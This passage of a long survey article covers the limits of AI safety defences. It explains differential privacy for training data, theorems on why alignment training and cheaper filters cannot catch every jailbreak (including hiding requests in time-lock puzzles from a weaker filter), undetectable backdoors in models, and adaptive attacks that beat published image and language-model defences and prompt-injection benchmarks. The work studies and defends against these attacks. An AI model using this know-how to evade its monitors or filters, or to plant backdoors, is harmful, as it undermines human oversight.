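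VaultGemma still appears to be the largest published language model trained privately from scratch. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits its team with the first such model at 1 billion weights, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* still used it as the leading example in May 2026. A model of that size is tiny compared with current commercial models. Developers can use DP-SGD on larger models if they apply it only during fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling the result "private" is misleading, because the model may already have memorized personal details from the much larger body of text it was trained on first.

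### Facts that appear more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee is for one sequence, but applying the definition repeatedly extends it to several copies. Adding one copy of a sequence to the dataset changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e². A second copy can change it by e² again, for a total factor of e⁴, or about 55. An attacker with a 1% false-positive rate might then detect up to 55% of such cases instead of 7.4%. With three copies, the factor is 403 and the bound is practically useless. These figures leave out δ, which also grows with each copy.

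Repetition is common in web text. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. VaultGemma's accounting treats identical sequences as separate records, so for seven copies the factor in the privacy guarantee is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. Long documents raise a similar problem because the training program cuts them into sequences of 1,024 tokens. A 5,000-token medical file would take up at least five records, each with its own guarantee.

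A developer could remove duplicates, or count everything from one author as a single record, which would need more noise for the same ε. But no choice of record can protect a fact that many unrelated people have written down. A private model can learn that Paris is the capital of France because millions of sequences contain that fact and removing any one makes no difference. If fifty websites copy a leaked home address, the same applies to the address. The privacy guarantee does not distinguish a secret that has spread from common knowledge, and a training method that blocked both would produce a model without common knowledge.

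### Does private training eliminate a class?

There is a good case that private training eliminates a vulnerability class by construction, and that it is the clearest example of a training method that does. It rules out a large dependence on any one record, which can be defined exactly without listing attacks. The limit holds for every record, including the most unusual one in the data, and for every attack on the finished model. It comes from the clipping and noise that the program applies at each step, so it holds even if training goes badly and produces a poor model. Safety fine-tuning comes with no such guarantee.

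The main objection is that differential privacy limits leaks without ruling them out. Safe code in an accepted Rust program has no use-after-free, whereas an attacker may learn something about a VaultGemma record, up to the bound. "Elimination" is a reasonable word only when ε is small, and it is a stretch at ε = 2. The guarantee is also hard for outsiders to check. A Rust programmer can run the compiler again, but nothing in VaultGemma's weights proves that Google clipped every gradient, since ordinary training could by chance have produced the same weights. Outsiders have to trust the training code, the random number generator, the sampling and the privacy accounting, or confirm them by auditing or repeating the run. The proofs need checking as well, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* offers a corrected version of the standard analysis.

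The class includes the leak of a diary that one person posted once, and much of what people mean by a model leaking its training data. It doesn't include the leak of a customer record that a chatbot reads while answering a question, because that record is in the prompt, not the training data. The definition also gives some protection against poisoning. If an attacker plants one sequence in the training data, the probability that the model acquires any particular bad behaviour can rise by a factor of at most 7.39, plus δ. However, an attacker who can plant one sequence can usually plant hundreds, and the guarantee weakens with each additional sequence, as it does with each copy of the leaked address.

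## Theorems on what training and filtering cannot guarantee

Differential privacy limits leaks of training data whatever the attack, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. To prevent that, developers train the model to refuse, and they filter its inputs and outputs, usually with smaller models. Nobody has proved that either method works on every input, and several groups have proved that neither can under certain assumptions. How much these theorems matter depends on how well their assumptions describe real models.

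### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good sources assign to it. The weight of the bad source before any prompt is α, which safety training makes small.

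A prompt shifts the weights. If the bad source is much likelier than the good one to have written the text so far, the continuation probably comes from the bad source as well. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad source after a prompt s are

(α / (1 − α)) · (P₋(s) / P₊(s))

Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad source is recognizable, meaning that each sentence drawn from it raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average. A prompt of n such sentences therefore multiplies the odds of the bad source by about e^(βn). If its initial weight α is one in a billion and β is 5, both within the ranges they estimated for Meta's Llama models, its weight rises to 0.3% after three sentences, about 33% after four, and about 99% after five.

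The theorem makes this exact. If the bad source averages no higher than γ on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), whatever the prompt, then some prompt brings the whole model's average below γ + ε. Such a prompt needs at most this many sentences:

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. With β = 5, training that makes α a thousand times smaller lengthens the prompt by less than a sentence and a half. The required length becomes infinite only when the bad source is completely removed (α = 0). In this model, training that weakens a behaviour without removing it does not eliminate the vulnerability class.

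Other common precautions also force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but they don't rule out the attack. If a developer generates 100 replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about one more sentence at β = 5. A system prompt lengthens the attack in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

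Wolf and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. They couldn't extract a bad source from a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned on disagreeable statements as a stand-in. About three sentences written by the copy turned the original model disagreeable, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. The conjecture rests on two behaviours, both far milder than helping someone build a weapon.

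The mixture assumption requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behavior. A model that ignores its prompt and is rude in 1% of its sentences, at random, has a non-zero probability of rudeness, but no prompt can make it ruder. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because a source that is always rude would need the same weight α in texts of every length. The probability of n rude sentences in a row is 0.01ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed positive α. Real language models respond to their prompts and tend to stay in a role once they have adopted it, so the mixture is a plausible description of them, but nobody has shown that safety training always leaves a persistent bad source behind.

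The theorem also gives only the length of a successful prompt, not the work needed to find one. The proof draws the prompt from the bad source, which attackers cannot access. If the model's weights are public, they can fine-tune a stand-in for that source, as Wolf and colleagues did. Otherwise they have to search for a prompt. The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes in the network's internal calculations while it runs, and Wolf and colleagues suggest such interventions as a direction for defence.

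### Filters that cost less than the model

A filter might catch the prompts that training misses, but it normally has to use much less computing power than the model it guards. If it were equally capable, a developer could use it in place of the model, and would then need a way to check the filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no filter with so much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

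Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a message in an ordinary-looking prompt so that a filter with less computing time than the model can't block the prompt without also blocking innocent ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in the 1990s to send messages that can't be read until later. Anyone can seal a message quickly, but opening it takes a set number of steps that must happen one after another, so extra processors don't help. To anyone who stops early, the sealed message looks like random noise. If a model can work on a prompt for an hour and its filter for only a second, the model can read a request that takes half an hour to open, but the filter can't distinguish it from noise. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

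The proof uses a special model that looks for sealed messages, opens them and obeys them, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do. In *Lecture 18*, the notes of an MIT lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain that every honest model has a malicious replacement that gets past the filter, but this doesn't imply that an honestly trained model is open to jailbreaks. They add that the theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model.

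The theorem therefore mostly concerns models from untrusted sources, which a buyer can't make safe by putting a small filter in front of them. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which goes further than their proof when applied to models in general. They concede that their model is contrived, but point out that a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts also seemed artificial until an attacker used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. The warning is fair, but one example doesn't show how often such flaws turn out to matter. A milder version of the gap probably affects models built in good faith too, since a large model may understand a rare language or an obscure allusion that a small filter misses. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

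Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for filters that check the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem requires harm that is hard to recognize. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. They note that if a program can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, building an output filter is trivial. A bomb recipe is closer to this easy case, so the theorem has less bearing on it.

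Some defences use a wrapper that rewrites suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a wrapper cannot be continuous, preserve the model's usefulness and make every output strictly safe all at once. The proof assigns each prompt a grade for how harmful the model's reply would be, and counts the prompt as safe if the grade is below a threshold. If the space of prompts is connected, so that one can move gradually from safe prompts to unsafe ones, some prompt lies exactly at the threshold, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. A wrapper that preserves usefulness leaves those safe prompts unchanged. If it is also continuous, so that a tiny change in the prompt never causes a jump in the rewritten prompt, it must leave the borderline prompt unchanged too, and the reply to that prompt is not strictly safe.

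A reply exactly on the threshold is only borderline unsafe, and Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption to prove that some clearly unsafe replies get through. The argument doesn't cover a wrapper that replaces every suspicious prompt with a fixed refusal, because such a wrapper is not continuous. They prove parallel results for discrete inputs, which suit text better. They state that their theorems don't rule out safety training, changes to the architecture, or defences that give up some usefulness.

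### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies what a dishonest trainer can hide in a model. In one example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's own test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the classifier from one trained honestly.

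Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors are possible in two settings. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, and the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier. The proof relies on digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor changes the classifier's answer only on inputs with a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one such input. However, someone who read the network's code might notice the part that checks signatures.

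In the other setting, the bank receives all the weights and the training data and still can't find the backdoor. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. It assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to networks in which training changes every layer, as in a modern language model.

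Retraining the classifier might not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that is a layer deeper, gives the same outputs, and does not change under further training by gradient descent. The bank could demand proof that the company ran the training correctly, but the proof would have to show that the random numbers were really random. It would also help only if the bank knew exactly which training procedure it wanted.

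These results are consistent with the certificates for Lipschitz networks. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for it would give a classifier that looked the same to every efficient test but had an adversarial example near every input. But a certificate that anyone can compute from the weights is itself an efficient test. If every honestly trained network passes it, a network with a backdoor that works within the certified distance must fail it. A training method whose networks always come with such certificates therefore cannot have an undetectable backdoor of that size. The theorem implies that no such certificate exists for the random networks in the second setting.

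### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as washing removes germs that nobody can see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, build on an idea from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, which means that it keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To work out 37 + 25, choose a random number, say 64, and make three calls to the program:

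1. 37 + 64 = 1 (modulo 100)
2. 25 − 64 = 61 (modulo 100)
3. 1 + 61 = 62

The random number cancels out. All three answers are right in at least 55% of attempts, since the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Tampering with the program's answer to 37 + 25 would have almost no effect, because the procedure almost never runs the program on that sum.

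Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same approach to machine learning models. Their method needs only the model's answers and assumes nothing about who trained the model. It does assume that the true answers for the task are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. In such tasks, the answers at other points determine the answer at the point of interest. No one knows of a similar relationship for recognizing cats or judging whether a paragraph is harmful, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

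Randomized smoothing also combines many answers from an untrusted model, but it queries the model at points close to the original input. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input without a noticeable loss of accuracy elsewhere. The smoothing certificate would still be valid, because it guarantees only that small changes to the input leave the answer the same, even if that answer is the one the trainer wanted.

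### Rice's theorem

These results concern particular defences, but Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits every program that checks other programs. It shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs do, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program deletes a file. Take any program p, and write a new program q with two steps:

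1. Simulate p without letting it touch any real files.
2. Delete a file.

The new program reaches step 2 only if p finishes, so running the checker on q would reveal whether p finishes, which Turing proved impossible to decide for every program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the general version of this proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies it to AI by assuming a function that judges whether each model output is acceptable. No program can then decide, for every possible model, whether all its outputs are acceptable.

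Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to a single run of a neural network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A program could in principle try them all, because the number is finite, but this would take far too much computation. If the model can run code and store notes for as long as it likes, the theorem can become relevant again. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that limits on computation count against any general procedure for certifying alignment, but accepts that particular properties of restricted systems may be easy to verify.

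Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any text. They show that a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some program can decide which outputs the policy forbids. Such a program could itself serve as the filter. Conversely, given a perfect filter, we can decide whether a text is forbidden by running the model on every prompt and every sequence of random choices, one after another, until it produces the text, and then checking whether the filter blocks it. This search always ends because the model can produce any text.

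A filter can easily enforce some policies exactly, such as a list of banned phrases. By Rice's theorem, no filter can block exactly those programs that do something harmful when run. Any filter that blocks all of them must also block infinitely many harmless programs.

A filter can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still rarely make a mistake in use. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. That filter is a long enough list of approved texts, and for some policies no general procedure can compile the list. A low average error rate also gives little protection against people who search for mistakes. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers succeed 10% of the time, at least one use in 10,000 ends in a forbidden output, however accurate the filter is on ordinary text.

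### A checkable subset of networks

Type systems avoid the limits of Rice's theorem by accepting only programs that follow checkable rules. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes the same approach for AI, where developers would build models from operations that provably preserve alignment instead of testing finished models.

A few kinds of neural networks already have guarantees that are checkable from their weights. Anyone can confirm that MalSets is monotone by reading the signs of the weights in its last layer, or that a Lipschitz network has a small bound by measuring how much each matrix can stretch a vector. Like type checking, neither check requires running the network on any input. The impossibility theorems don't apply to these guarantees, because the theorem by Ball and colleagues assumes a model that is free to open sealed messages, and Rice's theorem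 is about arbitrary programs.

Restricting networks to a checkable subset gives up much more than Rust's restrictions do, because most programs that Rust rejects have an accepted equivalent. A network outside the subset may have no equivalent inside it, which is why the monotone and Lipschitz networks lost accuracy. The subset must also guarantee something people want. A company could, for example, restrict a chatbot to choosing among 200 replies that its staff had approved. Whatever its weights, the chatbot could then never write a harmful text of its own, and a person could check the replies in an afternoon. But it also could not write a poem or fix a program. So far, nobody has found a set of networks that can hold an open-ended conversation and that a program can verify to be harmless.

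Another option is to let a learned function decline to answer. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a defence that Goldwasser and others proposed in 2020, in which a developer chooses a family of possible classifiers. The program abstains on an input if it finds two classifiers in the family that both fit all the training data but disagree about that input. If the correct classifier is in the family, every answer the program gives is right, however an attacker chose the input, because the correct classifier also fits the training data and so must agree with the answer.

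The defence is practical only if the program seldom abstains on ordinary inputs, which requires a simple family and many training examples. Large neural networks are not a simple family. For almost any new input, there are probably two networks with billions of weights that fit the same training data but disagree about that input, so the program would abstain nearly every time.

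## Attack experiments on trained defences, and rates in deployed models

Researchers run adaptive attacks on published defences to measure how often attacks succeed against an actual model, which can't be worked out from impossibility theorems. They then compare the results with the figures the designers reported. Image classifiers have the longest record of such tests.

### Re-testing the defences of image classifiers

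The standard search for adversarial examples follows a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. In 2018, ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted nine papers with defences that had no proof but were meant to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested them and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the image through so much computation that the gradient became too large or too small to follow.

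The adversarial examples still existed, but the standard search could no longer find them. When Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradient in other ways, accuracy under attack dropped to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. They also list warning signs that the designers could have checked for, such as random guessing finding adversarial examples where a systematic search finds none, which means the search is broken.

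Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working attack to defeat a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can work. Experiments can therefore disprove a guarantee but never prove one, because the next attack may succeed even after ten thousand have failed.

Designers tested their defences better after this. Almost none had tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them using only well-known techniques. In most cases accuracy fell to that of an undefended model. One defence used an activation function that its designers had chosen because it hides the gradient, although Athalye and colleagues had shown two years earlier that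 hiding the gradient doesn't work.

Many of the designers had copied an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the original papers had, but they had to tailor each one, and no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. They reported results for every defence they had initially selected, so they don't seem to have picked easy targets. They claim only that nobody had tested the underlying ideas properly, not that the ideas are worthless.

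### Adversarial training

One of the nine ICLR defences did about as well as its designers had reported. It came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trained networks on adversarial examples that a program generates during training. They begin by defining a set S of changes that the attacker may make. For the small CIFAR-10 images, the usual S contains every change that moves each of the 3,072 values by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Training then looks for weights θ that achieve

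min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where L measures the network's error on the altered image x + δ, whose correct label is y. For each batch of images, the program does two things:

1. It keeps the weights fixed and searches S for the change to each image that increases the error most.
2. It keeps the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on them.

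For each batch, adversarial training runs a new search for attacks against the updated network. Training on a fixed collection of attacks is different, because the network can learn to recognize those attacks without becoming robust.

If the maximum in the formula is small for some image, no change in S can fool the network on that image. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a guarantee, but a program can only search for the maximum and may miss it. To see how far short the search might fall, they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at very similar levels of error, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that attacks of this kind can't do much better, although Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated point with far larger error could still exist.

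Their network labelled 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, and more than 89% on an easier test with handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues later confirmed the CIFAR-10 result, measuring 47% with their own attacks. The network still mislabelled about half the CIFAR-10 images under attack, so the defence was far from eliminating the vulnerability class.

The record has risen since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every entry. The best CIFAR-10 network is 75.3% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on unaltered images. Most of that gain came several years ago, and recent gains have been small and have taken a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer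 and colleagues (2024) raised the record from 71% to 74% by training on 300 million artificial images. They predict from the trend across many smaller networks that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues also showed the attacked images to people and estimated that human accuracy would be only about 90%. The attacks had changed about a tenth of the images so much that the original label, such as "horse", no longer fitted. Some of the missing robustness therefore comes from a fault in the test, because S includes changes that should change the answer.

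Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel's 186 networks are less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a related design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

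Certified networks suggest how much of this robustness can be proved. On CIFAR-10, the networks in Bunzel's comparison that were adversarially trained against changes of Euclidean length 0.5 average 76.4% accuracy under attack. The Lipschitz network LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of only 55.8%, at the slightly shorter distance of 0.42. Some of the difference is probably real robustness that nobody can prove, and some may be vulnerability to attacks that nobody has found.

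### Why the robustness fades outside S

Training against one set of changes does not reliably protect a network from another. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a network trained against changes of up to 8 brightness steps per value. It labelled 48.1% of images correctly under attacks of that kind. Accuracy fell to 7.7% when the attacker could instead change any values as long as the changes added up to no more than 12, with each value measured from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest).

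The drop follows from the formula. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8 steps makes a total change of about 96, spread thinly over the image, while a budget of 12 is enough to turn a dozen values from black to white. Images with a few drastic changes lie outside S, so the search never produces them and training never adjusts the weights to handle them.

Croce and Hein could repair most of this by briefly training the network on several kinds of change. After three more passes through the data, it labelled about 42% of images correctly whichever of three kinds the attacker used, though its accuracy against the original kind fell to about 45%. The developer still has to specify each kind in advance. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that in a simple statistical setting a network can't be fully robust to several kinds at once,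 and reports that training against one kind sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) showed that existing defences gave little protection against four new kinds of change.

Some evidence suggests that a better choice of S would help. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures how different two images look to a person, instead of adding up differences between pixels, and trains against any change that is small by that measure. The resulting networks resisted several kinds of attack that were not used in training. This comes closer to defining a whole class without listing attacks, but the measure is computed by a neural network that may have weaknesses of its own.

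Adversarial training is still the best method of its type. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) judges that it remains robust in experiments but scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another. The paper also finds that no current defence combines scalability, a proof and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed vision-language models.

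### Twelve defences for language models

Many designers of defences for language models have gone back to testing them on known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but automated searches adapted to each defence reached rates above 90% on most of the twelve. The table gives the results for nine.

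| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction chosen to block known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model further to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
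| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate models that screen for attacks | above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate model that screens for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model takes the same action, the text it read must have prompted that action, which suggests an injection. Nasr and colleagues' attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, apparently by chance. They also got past StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train a model to separate instructions from data, and Data Sentinel, which hides a secret in a test prompt and checks whether the model repeats it.

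The designers' original figures were probably accurate for what they measured. Nasr and colleagues also found rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on a standard, fixed set of attacks, but nobody had adapted those attacks to either defence. Some designers had also built their defences from similar material. RPO's added instruction was optimized against earlier jailbreaks, and most of the screening models had trained on known attacks mixed with harmless text. A test with more attacks of the same sort mainly measures whether the defence recognizes attacks like those used to build it. The login page's filter for two hyphens would likewise block every attack in a collection where all of them contain two hyphens.

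Other designers ran automated attacks, but used generic ones with small computing budgets. Human attackers did better than both the automated search and the fixed attacks. In an online contest held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario they attacked. On a subset where the other two methods could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the fixed attacks in none.

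The 90% figures are success rates for determined attackers with a lot of computing power, not for casual attempts. In some tests, the attackers could also see a screening model's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues didn't tightly limit computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They argue that a defence that fails after a day of work on a cluster of ordinary chips isn't secure the way encryption is. They still recommend screening models as one layer among several because such models stop unsophisticated attacks.

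In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warns language model researchers that they may be repeating the history of image classifiers with worse tools. Image defences are comparatively easy to test because the attacker's goal is exactly defined and the gradient shows which changes to try. The attacker has to make the classifier get the label wrong while keeping the changes to the image within a set distance. Carlini says he can check such a defence in two days.

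Published papers still contained mistakes. Carlini demonstrates one in a paper from a top security conference. Running the paper's own attack raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to nearly 100%, which a working attack can't do. After Carlini changed one character in the test code, accuracy under attack was 5%.

For language models, harm has no exact definition, and text has no smooth gradient to follow. Carlini accepts that text may be easier to defend than images, because there are far fewer ways to change it, but he worries that nobody could tell whether a defence had succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' results fit this concern, since their most reliable attackers were people and no one can run a contest for every new defence. Carlini advises choosing problems that don't require solving adversarial examples.

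### Attack rates in deployed models

Some AI companies now publish attack rates for their own models. Many of the figures are for prompt injection against agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred, the best result among the leading models of late 2025. Bathgate's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives rates of 12.6% for one attempt and 87.8% for a hundred against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and 12.5% and 92% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

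Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) say in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the Opus 4.5 figures come from coding environments. That is probably a mistake, because the system card, the report Anthropic released with the model, lists Gray Swan's benchmark under tool use and has a separate section for coding.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten would succeed at least once 38% of the time and a hundred 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some targets are much harder to break than others. Each later attempt broke about one in 150 of the targets that had withstood the first ten. That is a real obstacle for an attacker, but the share of broken targets kept rising, and the data don't suggest a point at which it would stop. When a class has been eliminated, the number of attempts doesn't matter.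 A parameterized query, for example, treats every malicious name as data, however many an attacker tries.

The attack success rate also depends heavily on the model's environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

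Attack success rates have since fallen substantially. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a newer benchmark that measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
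| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These rates are for the models of July 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have come out since. They also can't be compared with the rates for Opus 4.5, which come from an older Gray Swan benchmark. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the older benchmark was replaced because Claude models had almost stopped failing it.

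According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 prepared attacks. The outside institutes' involvement makes the numbers more credible, although Anthropic helped to design a test on which its own models did best. The use of prepared attacks is a more serious limitation, because Nasr and colleagues showed how far a success rate can rise when attackers adapt to the specific model. The 2.0% is therefore better read as a minimum for a determined attacker's success rate. OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. VentureBeat notes that the GPT-5.5 system card reports robustness in only one setting, against attacks that OpenAI already knew.

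### What a low rate is worth

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the optimistic case. Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. Two months earlier, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, so the software around the model may explain much of the zero result. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% (at 95% confidence). The sample is not random, because attackers look for whatever the testers left out.

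In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). The admission is more persuasive because OpenAI sells agents and so has an incentive to say the opposite. Anthropic has been similarly cautious. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

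Many failed attacks can still justify confidence in a defence. Cryptographers rely on unproved assumptions partly because capable people have tried for decades to break them and a success would be obvious. Adversarial training has a modest record of this kind, but a commercial language model doesn't, because its developer replaces it within months and the testing has to start again.

Low rates do make attacks harder. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 200 on average to get past a model with a 0.5% rate and 500 at 0.2%. Someone who has to send every attempt to the victim, such as by email, may well be noticed before then. But an attacker who can use the same model through an ordinary account can test attacks privately and send only one that has worked. An attacker can also make up for a low rate by planting text where many agents will read it. At 0.2%, a page that a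 million agents visit would still mislead about 2,000 of them.

Whether a low failure rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. Spam filters and fraud detection are useful even though they miss some spam and fraud. A 0.2% failure rate is tolerable in an assistant that only summarizes news for one reader, since the worst result is usually a bad summary. It is much harder to accept in an agent that can send money or read a company's private files, because the attacker may need to succeed only once.

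## Attempts to separate instructions from data inside a language model

A parameterized query prevents SQL injection because the database finishes parsing the command before it receives the visitor's text. An agent that reads email would be much safer if its model had an equivalent mechanism that made it follow instructions only from its user and treat the emails as data. Researchers have tried to build one into the text that the model receives, its training, the vectors that represent its words, and the attention layers that combine those vectors.

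### The case that no boundary exists

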